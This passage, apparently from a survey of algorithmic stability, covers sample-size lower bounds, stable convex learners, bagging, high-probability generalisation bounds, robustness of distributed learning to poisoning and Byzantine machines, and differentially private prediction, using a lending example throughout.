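No learner can do much better than Theorem 1. Dagan and Feldman prove that if a γ-stable learner has average error at most α ≤ 1/4 on every realizable distribution, then

n ≥ (d − 1)/(8γα).

For d = 10, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is 2,250 records.

The proof, which follows one by Dwork and Feldman for private predictions, uses a population in which most applicants are alike and the rest belong to rare types. The population consists of d descriptions that the class shatters. One has probability 1 − 4α, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 4α equally. In the example, nine rare types together make up 20% of applicants. A fair coin decides whether each type repays, so records of one type give no information about another.

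If we flip the labels of all the records of one rare type, the resulting dataset was just as likely as the original, but the right decision for that type is now the opposite. An accurate learner must therefore change its prediction almost completely, but each replaced record can move the prediction by at most γ. With 2,250 records, each rare type has 50 records on average, so flipping them moves the prediction by at most about 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The learner's error probabilities on the two datasets therefore add up to at least 0.5, an average of 25% for each rare type. Since rare types make up 20% of applicants, the total error is at least 5%, which equals α. With fewer records, the error would exceed α.

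The table compares this lower bound with the two methods for d = 10 and α = 0.05. The columns for the methods leave out constants and logarithms.

| Stability rate γ | Random subset | List and exponential mechanism | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 450 |
| 0.01 | 400,000 | 24,000 | 2,250 |
| 0.001 | 4,000,000 | 204,000 | 22,500 |

The lower bound holds even in the realizable setting. Agnostic learners also need about d/α² records regardless of stability, so Theorem 1 is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues have since achieved the same order for differentially private predictions. For classes with d = 1, such as thresholds, the lower bound is 0, and the previous section's bound, γ ≥ (1 − 2α)/n, is stronger.

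The construction also shows that a stable learner does worst on unusual applicants, because it needs many similar records before it can make a firm prediction. Dagan and Feldman cite a 2019 result by Feldman that uniformly stable learners are inherently suboptimal for long-tailed distributions, in which such rare types together make up a substantial share of the population.

### Learners that minimise a convex loss

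Many lenders fit a numerical score f(w, x) by adjusting a vector of weights w, as in logistic regression, rather than searching a class of yes-or-no classifiers. Dwork and Feldman adapt known results on loss stability to show that two standard ways of fitting such a score have uniform prediction stability without subsampling. The rate here is the largest change in the score. If the lender clips the score to [0, 1] and approves with that probability, the rate also bounds the total variation distance.

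The results use two constants. Moving w by a distance t changes any score by at most L_f · t, and changing a score by t changes the loss by at most L_ℓ · t. If the loss is also λ-strongly convex in w, the average loss rises by at least λt²/2 at distance t from its minimum. The learner that minimises the average loss then has rate

γ = 4L_f²L_ℓ/(λn).

To see why, let w and w′ be the weights that minimise the average loss on neighbouring datasets S and S′, and let t be the distance between them. Moving from w to w′ raises the loss on S by at least λt²/2, and moving from w′ to w raises the loss on S′ by at least as much. The two average losses differ in one of n records, so these increases add up to at most 2L_fL_ℓt/n, and t is therefore at most 2L_fL_ℓ/(λn). The stated rate is twice this bound multiplied by L_f, which converts a change in weights into a change in score. With L_f = L_ℓ = 1,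 λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the rate is 0.004.

A score that is linear in several features does not have a strongly convex loss, because some changes in w leave a given borrower's score unchanged. The usual remedy is to add a penalty λ‖w‖², which favours small weights. A larger λ makes the learner more stable but makes it fit the data less closely. If the weights lie in a ball of radius R, setting λ = 2L_fL_ℓ/(R√n) balances the two effects. The rate is then 2RL_f/√n, and the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most 4RL_fL_ℓ/√n. With all constants equal to 1 and n = 10,000, the rate is 0.02 and the excess loss is at most 0.04.

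Gradient descent can be stable without a penalty if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually with w. The version that Dwork and Feldman analyse starts at w = 0 and goes through the records once. At each record it takes a step of η = R/(L_fL_ℓ√n) times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, it moves back to the region's nearest point. It returns the average of all the weight vectors it visits. Using work by Hardt, Recht and Singer, they give a rate of RL_f/√n and an excess loss of at most 2RL_fL_ℓ/√n, provided that the smoothness constant is at most 2/η. With the same constants as before, the rate is 0.01 and the excess loss is at most 0.02.

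This is because two runs on neighbouring datasets are identical until they reach the replaced record, where their different steps leave them at most 2ηL_fL_ℓ = 2R/√n apart. All later steps use the same records, and a small enough step on a smooth convex loss never moves two points further apart. If the replaced record comes first, almost all the weight vectors differ, and the change in score can approach 2RL_f/√n, twice the stated rate. Going through the records in random order reduces the expected change to RL_f/√n, because the replaced record then comes halfway through on average. A lender worried about tampering should therefore shuffle its records.

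Splitting the data and averaging the resulting models can lower the rate of gradient descent further. With 40,000 records and all constants equal to 1, a single run has a rate of 0.005 and an excess loss of at most 0.01. Four runs on 10,000 records each have a rate of 0.01, and averaging them reduces it to 0.0025, but the bound on the excess loss rises to 0.02. For strongly convex losses with fixed λ, splitting the data this way does not lower the rate, because each model has a quarter of the records and therefore four times the rate, which averaging then divides by four.

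Both methods run efficiently, and their guarantees do not depend on the VC dimension or the number of features. However, the guarantees bound the excess convex loss, which can differ from the share of wrong decisions. They also require a loss that is convex in the weights, and the training losses of neural networks generally are not convex.

### What averaging does for typical records

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, averages models trained on many random subsets of the data. The random-subset learner above is a bagged ensemble if the lender reports its approval probability as a score. Its rate γ is then the probability p that a subset contains a given record. The average record affects the prediction much less than this worst case.

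Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved this for any base learner with bounded outputs and any training set. In their simulation of logistic regression with 500 records and 200 features, removing one record changed the prediction much less when they averaged models trained on random halves of the data. In September 2026, Barber and Samworth generalised the result to ensembles built with any random alteration of the data, such as subsampling or added noise, and to any distribution over the changes that the ensemble should withstand. Their main theorem bounds the average squared change in the ensemble's prediction by a quantity that depends on these two choices but not on the base learner. In effect, this quantity is the average squared change for the worst possible base learner with outputs between 0 and 1, so no better bound can hold for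 all such learners.

They also show that every algorithm with outputs in [0, 1] is an ensemble for which the bound is exact. For example, an ensemble can reproduce an output of 0.7 by replacing the data with one fixed dataset 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and using a base learner that outputs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. This shows that the framework is general, but it does not help a lender build a stable learner.

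For removing a random record from a bagged ensemble, the bound on the average squared change is

p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

With p = 1/2 and n = 1,001, this is the earlier figure of 1/4,000. Total variation distance gives the weaker bound p², which does not shrink as n grows, because it allows a different worst-case base learner for each record, while the ensemble has only one. Removing record i changes the ensemble's prediction by the covariance between the base learner's output and the event that the subset contains record i, divided by 1 − p. For different records, these events are independent or nearly so, and an output cannot be strongly correlated with many independent events at once. Since an output between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, the squared changes for all n records add up to at most about p/(4(1 − p)).

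For the learner with 400,000 records and p = 0.01, this total is about 0.0025. The root-mean-square change from removing a record is 0.00008, compared with 0.01 in the worst case. At most 25 records can each move a given prediction by the full 0.01, but an attacker can write a replacement record that becomes one of the 25.

Adding noise to the data produces a similar gap. Suppose that each record is a number between −1 and 1, the ensemble averages over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2, and a corruption replaces one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 with another number in the same range. The bound of Barber and Samworth gives a root-mean-square change of at most 0.007, but the total variation distance between the noisy datasets can be as large as 0.38, however many records there are.

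None of these ensemble bounds covers accuracy, and Barber and Samworth leave open how much different kinds of averaging change the original algorithm's predictions.

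## From stability to bounds on generalisation error

A lender that knows its learner's rate γ can bound how far its training error L_S is likely to fall below the error L_D on new applicants. The quantity ℓ(S, z) is the probability that a learner trained on S gives the wrong label for a record z = (x, y). Replacing one record of S changes this probability by at most γ. L_S is the average of ℓ(S, z) over the training records z₁, …, zₙ, and L_D is the average over new records from D.

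### The average gap

To bound the average gap, we draw a training set S and one extra record z′ from D, and let Sⁱ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

1. The average of ℓ(S, z′) is the average error on new data, because z′ plays no part in the training.
2. The average of ℓ(S, zᵢ) equals the average of ℓ(Sⁱ, z′). Both test the learner on the record in position i of its own training set, and since all the records are independent draws from D, it makes no difference which of them we call z′.
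3. S and Sⁱ differ in one record, so ℓ(S, z′) and ℓ(Sⁱ, z′) differ by at most γ.

Averaging over all positions i gives

|E[L_D − L_S]| ≤ γ,

where E is the average over the draw of S. Bousquet and Elisseeff give this swap as a lemma. With γ = 0.01, a learner with an average training error of 8% has an average error of at most 9% on new applicants, however rich its class of classifiers.

The bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose a learner predicts the recorded label with probability 1/2 + γ/2 for applicants in the records, and picks either label with equal probability for everyone else. Replacing one record changes the probability of any prediction by at most γ. If no two borrowers in the records match, the training error is 1/2 − γ/2 and the error on new data is 1/2, so the gap is γ/2 on every training set.

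A lender has only one training set, and the gap on that set can be large even when the average gap is small. The gap could be +0.3 on half of all training sets and −0.3 on the other half, with an average of 0. Markov's inequality, the usual way to get from an average to a probability, requires a quantity that is never negative, so it can't be applied directly to this gap.

### Bounds for a single training set

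Even if a learner ignores its records, so that γ = 0, its training error is an average over n random records and can differ from L_D by about √(log(1/β)/n), where β is the permitted probability of failure. A bound on generalisation error must also account for how much a positive γ adds to this sampling error.

Bousquet and Elisseeff answered it with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of n independent records that changes by at most c when one record changes. Such a function exceeds its average by more than c√(n ln(1/β)/2) with probability at most β. For the gap, c = 2γ + 1/n. Replacing a record changes L_D by at most γ. It changes L_S by at most γ through the retrained learner, and by at most another 1/n because one of the n tested records is new. With probability at least 1 − β, therefore,

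L_D ≤ L_S + γ + (2γ√n + 1/√n) √(ln(1/β)/2).

*Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) restates the 2002 theorem for removals, and its formula agrees with this one when γ is twice the removal rate. At the lowest useful rate, γ = 1/n, the bound is good. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, it limits the gap to 0.037. But the factor √n makes the bound useless once γ reaches 1/√n, and the convex learners of the previous section have rates of order 1/√n when tuned for the lowest expected loss.

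The bound stood for 16 years. Feldman and Vondrák then improved it in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, starting with the average squared gap:

E[(L_D − L_S)²] ≤ 16γ² + 2/n.

The proof tests each record on a learner that did not train on it. For a learner trained with a fresh record in place of zᵢ, let gᵢ be the error on new data minus the error at zᵢ, averaged over the fresh record. By stability, the mean of the n numbers gᵢ is within 2γ of the gap. Each gᵢ averages to zero over the draw of zᵢ, because zᵢ is now a new record to the learner. Changing a different record zⱼ moves gᵢ by at most 2γ. When the product gᵢgⱼ is averaged, every term is zero except the product of zⱼ's effect on gᵢ and zᵢ's effect on gⱼ, so the average is at most 4γ². The average square of the mean of the gᵢ is therefore at most 4γ² + 1/n. Accounting for the difference of up to 2γ between this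 mean and the gap, and using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², gives the stated bound. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is then at most √((16γ² + 2/n)/β) with probability at least 1 − β.

This grows quickly as β shrinks, so the same paper also proves a bound that depends on β only through a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − β, the gap is below

8√((2γ + 1/n) ln(8/β)).

The proof uses about 1/β hypothetical, independent training sets. If the gap exceeded t with probability above β on each, the largest gap would exceed t more often than not, so it is enough to bound the expected largest gap. The exponential mechanism, with the gap as its score, picks a training set whose gap is about (2γ + 1/n) ln(1/β)/ε below the largest. Because this choice is itself stable, the swap argument bounds the chosen set's expected gap by about γ + ε. Balancing the shortfall against ε gives ε ≈ √((2γ + 1/n) ln(1/β)),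 which is the source of the square root in the bound. The lender doesn't have to draw the extra training sets or run the mechanism.

A year later, Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, replaced √γ by γ times logarithms. Their bound is a constant times

γ log n · log(n/β) + √(log(1/β)/n).

They first hold most of the records fixed and apply the 2002 argument to the remaining n′, chosen at random. Ignoring factors that depend on β, this gives a bound of γ√n′ + 1/√n′, which is smallest at n′ = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ. For γ = 0.01, that means 100 records and a bound of 0.2. This step alone recovers the 2018 rate. When only n′ records vary, the error at any given point stays within roughly γ√n′ of its mean. They therefore subtract the mean and cut off rare large values, which shrinks the range of the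 errors from 1 to about γ√n′ and reduces the sampling error over n′ records from 1/√n′ to about γ. Repeating this at about log n scales produces the factor log n.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and reduced log(n/β) to log(1/β). They group the n records into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up to the whole set. In a block of b records, averaging out the block's other records changes each gᵢ by about γ√b. With the records outside the block fixed, these b changes are independent, so they partly cancel and their sum is about √b · γ√b = γb. All n/b blocks together contribute about γn, or γ after division by n. Each level of grouping adds the same amount, and 10,000 records need 14 levels. Bousquet and colleagues also explain that the 2002 argument is weak because it ignores cancellation, and would give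 the same result if all n deviations were copies of one random variable.

### The exact dependence on γ

Whether the factor log n was necessary remained open until August 2026, when Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it. They prove that with probability at least 1 − β,

|L_D − L_S| ≤ e [33γ ln(e²/β) + √((2/n) ln(e²/β))].

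Their proof handles all scales at once. It first bounds the average of an exponential of the sum of the gᵢ when each record is a random sign, +1 or −1. This leads to a product whose average equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map on the set of sign sequences. Stability makes it unlikely that the map has many fixed points, whatever the value of n. To extend the result to arbitrary records, they pair each record with an independent copy and use a random sign to choose between the two.

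Lower bounds took almost as long, and *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) gave the first one for an actual learner. Like the biased coin above, this learner slightly favours what it has recorded, and the population is so varied that repeats are rare. For losses between 0 and 1, its gap is at least γ/4 + 1/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. This settles the dependence on γ and n when β is constant, but not the dependence on β itself. Bousquet and colleagues had a candidate for the missing log(1/β) factor, but it used functions whose values grow with n, which no learner with a bounded loss can produce.

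Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, closed this gap in the same month as the new upper bound. For any large n and any γ, the paper constructs a single learning problem and a deterministic γ-stable learner with losses between 0 and 1. The gap is at least a constant times

min{1, γ log(1/β) + √(log(1/β)/n)}

with probability at least β, for every β between roughly e^(−cn) and 1/e, where c is a constant. Each record carries an enormous number of random signs. Occasionally one of them happens to be +1 on far more than half of the training records, and the learner starts to use it only once the imbalance passes a threshold. The learner's loss on the training set then falls, while its expected loss on new data stays the same.

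Together, the two results determine the best possible bound from γ alone, up to constants. The number of signs in Dewasurendra's construction grows exponentially with n, so ordinary learners may well do better. Proving that they do requires a further property, such as curvature of the loss or a limited number of features.

### Two worked cases

The table compares the bounds for a failure probability of β = 0.05, with natural logarithms and all constants set to 1. Both cases have γ = 1/√n. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information.

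| Method | Bound with constants set to one | n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 | n = 1,000,000, γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded differences (2002) | (γ√n + 1/√n)√log(1/β) | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| Stable selection (2018) | (√γ + 1/√n)√log(1/β) | 0.19 | 0.056 |
| Recursion (2019) | γ log n · log(n/β) + √(log(1/β)/n) | 1.14 | 0.23 |
| Nested blocks (2019) | γ log n · log(1/β) + √(log(1/β)/n) | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| No factor log n (2026) | γ log(1/β) + √(log(1/β)/n) | 0.047 | 0.0047 |

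The oldest bound is vacuous in both cases, and more data does not help while γ stays at 1/√n. The nested-block bound has a better rate than the 2018 bound, but its logarithmic factors make it higher at 10,000 records, and it is lower only in the larger case. The 2026 bound is the lowest in both.

Constants change this picture considerably. With its published constants, the 2018 selection bound gives 2.6 for 10,000 records and 0.81 for a million, while the 2026 bound gives 4.6 and 0.46. Chebyshev's inequality with the second-moment bound gives 0.19 and 0.019. At this failure probability, the Chebyshev argument, which is the simplest of those since 2002, is the only one that guarantees anything for 10,000 records, and it gives a much smaller bound than the others for a million.

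The logarithmic bounds are meant for much smaller failure probabilities. Suppose the lender trains 100 versions of its learner with different settings and keeps the one with the lowest training error. To cover whichever version it keeps, the lender needs a failure probability of 0.05/100 for each. The Chebyshev bound then rises tenfold, to 0.19 with a million records, while log(1/β) rises only from 3.0 to 7.6.

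A lender that only wants to know its error rate can estimate it more easily by keeping 1,000 records out of training and testing on those. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error is then within 0.04 of the test error with probability 95%, for any learner. Stability bounds are more useful before training, for deciding how much data a method needs. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had shown that minimising a convex loss with a penalty on large weights achieves the best possible expected loss, and had conjectured that a high-probability version holds. Feldman and Vondrák proved it, with an excess loss of order log(n/β)/√n. Their 2018 bound gave only n^(−1/3), which for a million records is 0.01 rather than 0.001, ignoring logarithms and constants.

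### A multiplicative bound for private predictions

An additive bound is weak when the learner is very accurate. If the training error is 0.1%, adding γ = 0.01 allows an average error of 1.1%, eleven times as much. Dwork and Feldman instead bound the ratio of the two errors, for learners whose prediction at each single point is ε-differentially private. Such learners also have uniform prediction stability with rate at most e^ε − 1, but privacy is a stronger condition because it limits the relative change in a small error probability.

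Let S′ be a second set of n independent records, and let L_S′ be the average error on S′ of the learner trained on S. With many records, L_S′ is close to L_D. For every whole number k ≥ 1,

E[(L_S′)ᵏ] ≤ e^(k²ε) · E[(L_S)ᵏ].

Here k is the order of the moment, not a poisoning budget. For k = 1, the proof uses the same swap as before, but with a factor of e^ε instead of a difference of γ. If ε = 0.01 and the average training error is 0.1%, the average error on new data is at most 0.101%.

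For larger k, we expand the kth power into products of k error probabilities, each at a different choice of records from S′. To turn these into training errors, we move all k records into the training set. That takes up to k replacements, which can change each error probability by a factor of e^(kε), and therefore the product of k probabilities by a factor of e^(k²ε).

If the whole trained model is ε-differentially private, the factor is only e^(kε). The product of the k errors is then a function of one private output, the model, so the k replacements contribute a factor of e^(kε) once rather than once for each error. With ε = 0.01 and k = 10, the factor is 2.72 for private predictions and 1.11 for private models. With k = 20, the factors are 55 and 1.22.

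High moments control rare events, so this difference weakens the guarantee for a single training set. Dwork and Feldman show that if the training error never exceeds a, then the error on the second set, L_S′, exceeds a · e^(2√(ε ln(1/β))) with probability at most β. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.41, so if the training error never exceeds 1%, the error on the second set is at most 1.41% with probability at least 95%. They ask whether √ε in the exponent could be replaced by a multiple of ε. They needed the moment bound for a private threshold learner whose predictions are too complicated for arguments based on VC dimension.

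Their result also covers (ε, δ)-privacy, for which the bound adds kδ to the training error before raising it to the kth power. Uniform prediction stability is the case ε = 0 and δ = γ. Setting k = 1 then gives E[L_S′] ≤ E[L_S] + γ, which is the upper half of the bound at the start of this section.

### Limits of the bounds

For a randomised learner, all these bounds concern error averaged over its random numbers. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin for every prediction in 99% of runs, and in the other 1% memorises its training records and tosses coins only for people not in them. Its rate is at most 0.01 and its average gap is 0.005, but one run in 100 has a gap of 1/2. If the lender draws new random numbers for every applicant, the average is what matters, and the observed training error will be close to it. A lender that trains one model and keeps it needs a guarantee for that model. Elisseeff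 and colleagues obtain such guarantees by comparing the learner's losses after training on each of two datasets with the same random numbers, and averaging the size of the change. For stochastic gradient descent, which picks its training records at random, Feldman and Vondrák show that almost all runs are about as stable as the average run. Their bound for a single run is worse by at most a logarithmic factor.

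Uniform stability is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. A deterministic learner that picks the income threshold with the fewest training mistakes has γ = 1, so none of the bounds above limits its gap. It still generalises well when n is large, because thresholds have VC dimension 1 and every threshold's training error is therefore close to its true error. Bousquet and Elisseeff cite a 1999 result by Kearns and Ron that any algorithm searching a class of finite VC dimension, as this one does, is stable in a weaker sense. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2004), in *Statistical Learning*, show that for empirical risk minimisation a suitable form of stability is necessary and sufficient for consistency, meaning that the error approaches the lowest in the class as n grows.

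A small gap doesn't imply a small error. A learner that predicts by tossing a fair coin has no gap on average but is wrong half the time. Many modern networks fit their training data perfectly, so their training error is 0 and the gap equals the error on new data, L_D. No general bound can guarantee that it is small. Bousquet and colleagues suggest comparing L_D with the leave-one-out error instead, which tests each record on a model trained without it. They add that proving useful stability for realistic learners of this kind needs more work.

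Finally, the records must be independent draws from the distribution that produces new applicants. Otherwise, zᵢ and z′ are not interchangeable and the swap fails. Suppose the lender's 10,000 records are ten loans each from 1,000 borrowers. The independent units are then the borrowers, and replacing one changes ten records, so the bound on the average gap rises from γ to 10γ. Records chosen by an attacker are not draws from D, so a bound for a poisoned sample needs an extra term for the replaced records.

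### Poisoned data and faulty machines

Tampering can also damage stability itself. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, by Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), measures this damage when many machines train one model together. Each machine computes a gradient, the direction in which the model should move to fit that machine's records, and a central server combines the gradients into one step. Of n machines, f misbehave, and the server isn't told which. Here n and f count machines rather than records, and each honest machine holds m records.

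Boudou and colleagues compare data poisoning with Byzantine failures. Under data poisoning, the bad machines run the correct program on corrupted records, which the attacker must choose before training starts. Under Byzantine failures, the bad machines can send the server anything, and can adapt what they send to all the honest machines' messages. Earlier work had found that both do similar harm to the training loss, although in experiments Byzantine attacks often led to worse results on new data.

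The server in their main analysis averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another, which limits the influence of outliers. They then ask how much the loss can change when one record on an honest machine changes. For convex losses, and up to a common factor that depends on the step size, the number of steps and the steepness of the loss, poisoning makes the stability rate

f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m).

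The first term is the effect of the poisoning, and the second is the ordinary effect of one record among (n − f)m. With 15 machines, one of them poisoned, and 1,000 records on each, the first term is 0.071 and the second is 0.00007, so a single poisoned machine makes the guarantee about a thousand times weaker.

An example with three machines, one of which may be poisoned, shows where the instability comes from. Their gradients are 0, −1 and 0.999, and the server averages the two that are closest together. These are 0 and 0.999, so the average is positive. If one altered record shifts the first machine's gradient from 0 to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, so the average is negative and the model moves in the opposite direction. This can happen even if the poisoned data stay the same, as long as they make the distances between the two candidate pairs nearly equal.

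For Byzantine failures, the first term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when at least a third of the machines are faulty. With 15 machines, 7 of them faulty, this expression equals 2.65, compared with 0.875 for poisoning. The attacker benefits from seeing the honest machines' messages, because the faulty machines can change what they send once a message reveals the altered record. They can also send values that no real record would produce.

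Boudou and colleagues show that the difference between poisoning and Byzantine failures extends to generalisation error, using a constructed problem in which the average generalisation gap is exactly proportional to the stability rate. They simulated it with 15 machines holding one record each, for 1 to 7 bad machines. The gap under poisoning closely matched the theoretical bound, and their Byzantine attack produced a larger gap for every number of bad machines. When fewer than a third of the machines are bad, however, they have no matching lower bound, and it is open whether Byzantine failures are worse by more than a constant factor.

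Cryptographic proofs could therefore provide a partial defence. They can show that a machine ran the agreed program on the records it committed to at the start, without revealing those records. This would limit a Byzantine attacker to poisoning the data, but the proofs cannot detect whether the committed records were false.

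## Differentially private prediction

Uniform prediction stability limits how far the probability of a label can move, while differential privacy also limits the ratio by which it can change. Dwork and Feldman applied the privacy condition to single predictions. A learner A gives (ε, δ)-private predictions if

Pr[A(S, x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′, x) = y] + δ

for all neighbouring datasets S and S′, every test point x and both labels y. With δ = 0, the predictions are ε-private. Anyone who asks the lender for one decision then learns little about any past borrower, because a different record in that borrower's place would have made the same answer almost as likely. The model itself stays with the lender.

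A real service answers many queries, and the person asking can choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Dwork and Feldman therefore apply the condition to the whole exchange of queries and answers. Whatever strategy the person follows, changing one training record may change the distribution of the exchange only within the limits set by ε and δ. The service can store earlier queries and use them. Most of their results concern a single query, which is the case closest to uniform prediction stability.

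### From privacy to stability

Let p and p′ be the approval probabilities on two neighbouring datasets, with p′ the larger. If the predictions are ε-private, then p′ ≤ e^ε · p, so

p′ − p ≤ (e^ε − 1)p ≤ e^ε − 1.

Dagan and Feldman note this rate. It is useful for small ε, but at ε = 1 it equals 1.72, which gives no information because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The condition for refusals gives a better rate. The refusal probability falls from 1 − p to 1 − p′, so 1 − p ≤ e^ε(1 − p′), and therefore p′ − p ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − p′). Adding this to the first inequality gives

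2(p′ − p) ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − (p′ − p)),

and solving for the difference gives

p′ − p ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

The rate is now 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.05 for ε = 0.1. For small ε, this is about half the rate from the first argument. No smaller rate holds for all ε-private predictions, because approval probabilities of 1/(1 + e^ε) and e^ε/(1 + e^ε) satisfy the privacy condition and differ by tanh(ε/2). With a positive δ, the same steps give a rate of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

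This rate also limits membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses the known result that an attacker who starts from even odds and sees an (ε, δ)-private output guesses correctly with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 73.11%. The best guess between two equally likely distributions succeeds with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is their total variation distance, so for δ = 0 the bound is equivalent to TV ≤ tanh(ε/2).

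### From stability to privacy

Stability with rate γ is the same as (0, γ)-private prediction. This is weak protection on its own, since even δ = 1/n allows an algorithm to publish a random record. Predictions can also reveal records. A lender might refuse everyone, except that with probability 0.01 it looks the applicant up in its records and approves if it finds a repaid loan. Its stability rate is 0.01, but a single approval proves that the applicant repaid a loan. If the lender draws new random numbers each time, 300 queries about one such borrower produce at least one approval with probability 95%.

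The leak arises because one label is impossible on one dataset and merely rare on its neighbour. Dagan and Feldman remove it by flipping the predicted label with probability α. The approval probability becomes α + (1 − 2α)p, which is never below α or above 1 − α. Replacing one record still moves it by at most γ, so either label's probability grows by a factor of at most

(α + γ)/α = 1 + γ/α.

If γ = εα, this factor is 1 + ε, which is less than e^ε, so the predictions are ε-private. In the example, flipping 1% of labels gives an approval probability of 0.01 for people without a repaid loan and 0.0198 for people with one. An approval now at most doubles the odds that the person repaid.

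Flipping adds at most α to the error. A lender that wants a total excess error of α can allow α/2 for the learner and α/2 for the flips. The learner then needs a rate of αε/2, which is 0.0025 for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

For learners that output a number, Dwork and Feldman add Laplace noise of scale γ/ε, whose density at z is proportional to exp(−ε|z|/γ). Replacing a record moves the prediction by at most γ, which changes the exponent at any output by at most ε. (They write the scale as ε/γ in their proof, but use the correct value, γ/ε, in the error calculation.) The average size of the noise is γ/ε, so a more stable learner needs less of it. If changing the prediction by t changes the loss by at most L_ℓ · t, the noise adds at most L_ℓγ/ε to the expected loss. With γ = 0.004 from the earlier strongly convex example, ε = 0.1 and L_ℓ = 1, this bound is 0.04.

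The noise adds less to a smooth loss, because positive and negative errors cancel to first order. The added loss is at most σγ²/ε², where σ measures how fast the slope of the loss can change. Gradient descent on 10,000 records, with all constants equal to 1, had a stability rate γ of 0.01 and an excess loss of at most 0.02. Making its predictions private with ε = 0.1 adds at most 0.01. The noise adds about as much loss as the sampling error does when ε is around n^(−1/4), and Dwork and Feldman call this level of privacy essentially free.

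These guarantees do not depend on the number of weights in the model. But a lender that publishes ε-private weights needs an amount of data that grows in proportion to the number of weights, and Dwork and Feldman cite a 2014 result showing that this is unavoidable in the worst case.

### The soft majority vote

For the realizable setting, Dwork and Feldman combine models trained on disjoint parts of the data. The lender splits its records into r parts and trains an ordinary model on each. For an applicant x, let v be the number of models that approve minus the number that refuse. The lender approves with probability

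e^(εv/2)/(1 + e^(εv/2)).

Changing one record affects only one model, so v changes by at most 2 and the exponent by at most ε. The probability of either label therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε, so the predictions are ε-private.

The proof of accuracy uses r = ⌈6 ln(4/α)/ε⌉ parts, with each model trained to error at most α/4. On average over applicants, at most a fraction α/4 of the models answer wrongly. By Markov's inequality, at most 3α/4 of applicants receive wrong answers from a third or more of the models. For all other applicants, the correct answer leads by at least r/3 votes, so the probability of a mistake is at most e^(−εr/6) ≤ α/4. The total error is therefore at most 3α/4 + α/4 = α.

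With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the lender needs 263 parts. If 10 of the 263 models are wrong about an applicant, the soft vote is wrong about 5 times in a million, while a model picked at random is wrong 3.8% of the time.

The random pick is more stable than the soft vote. Its rate is 1/263, or 0.0038, while the soft vote's is about 0.025, because near a tie one changed model can move the approval probability from 0.4875 to 0.5125. But the random pick is not ε-private for any ε, because when all the models refuse and one of them changes its answer, the approval probability rises from 0 to 0.0038, an infinite ratio. The soft vote is much more stable than the random pick when the models agree, which is when rare answers, the ones that reveal most, occur.

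Each part needs about d/α records, so the total is about d/(εα), ignoring constants and logarithms. Dwork and Feldman prove that this is close to optimal. For d above some constant, any learner whose predictions are (ε, ε/3)-private and whose error is at most α with probability at least 11/12 needs at least d/(32εα) records. The proof flips the labels of one rare type of applicant, as in the lower bound for stable learners.

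For δ = 0, converting privacy to stability gives a larger constant. A learner with ε-private predictions has a stability rate γ of at most tanh(ε/2), which is less than ε/2. Substituting ε/2 for γ in Dagan and Feldman's lower bound of (d − 1)/(8γα) shows that such a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(4εα) records if its average error is at most α ≤ 1/4.

### Thresholds on a line

Thresholds show most clearly how much data the lender saves by keeping its model secret. Dwork and Feldman predict for them with a walk over the sorted records:

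1. Sort the past borrowers by income and start with v = 0.
2. Go through the borrowers whose income is at most x, in increasing order. Add 1 to v for a repaid loan and subtract 1 for a default.
3. After each step, move v back to c if it exceeds c, or to −c if it falls below −c.
4. Approve with probability e^(εv/2)/(1 + e^(εv/2)).

The cap c limits the influence of distant records on the walk. Suppose that everyone below some income defaulted and everyone above it repaid. Without a cap, 5,000 defaults would take v to −5,000, and the lender would favour approval only after 5,000 repayments had offset them. With c = 74, v reaches zero after 74 repayments and its upper limit after 148.

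Removing a record changes v by at most 1 when the walk passes it. Later steps are the same with or without the record, and capping never moves two values further apart, so the final values differ by at most 1. Replacing a record is one removal and one insertion, so it changes v by at most 2. The predictions are therefore ε-private, as in the soft vote.

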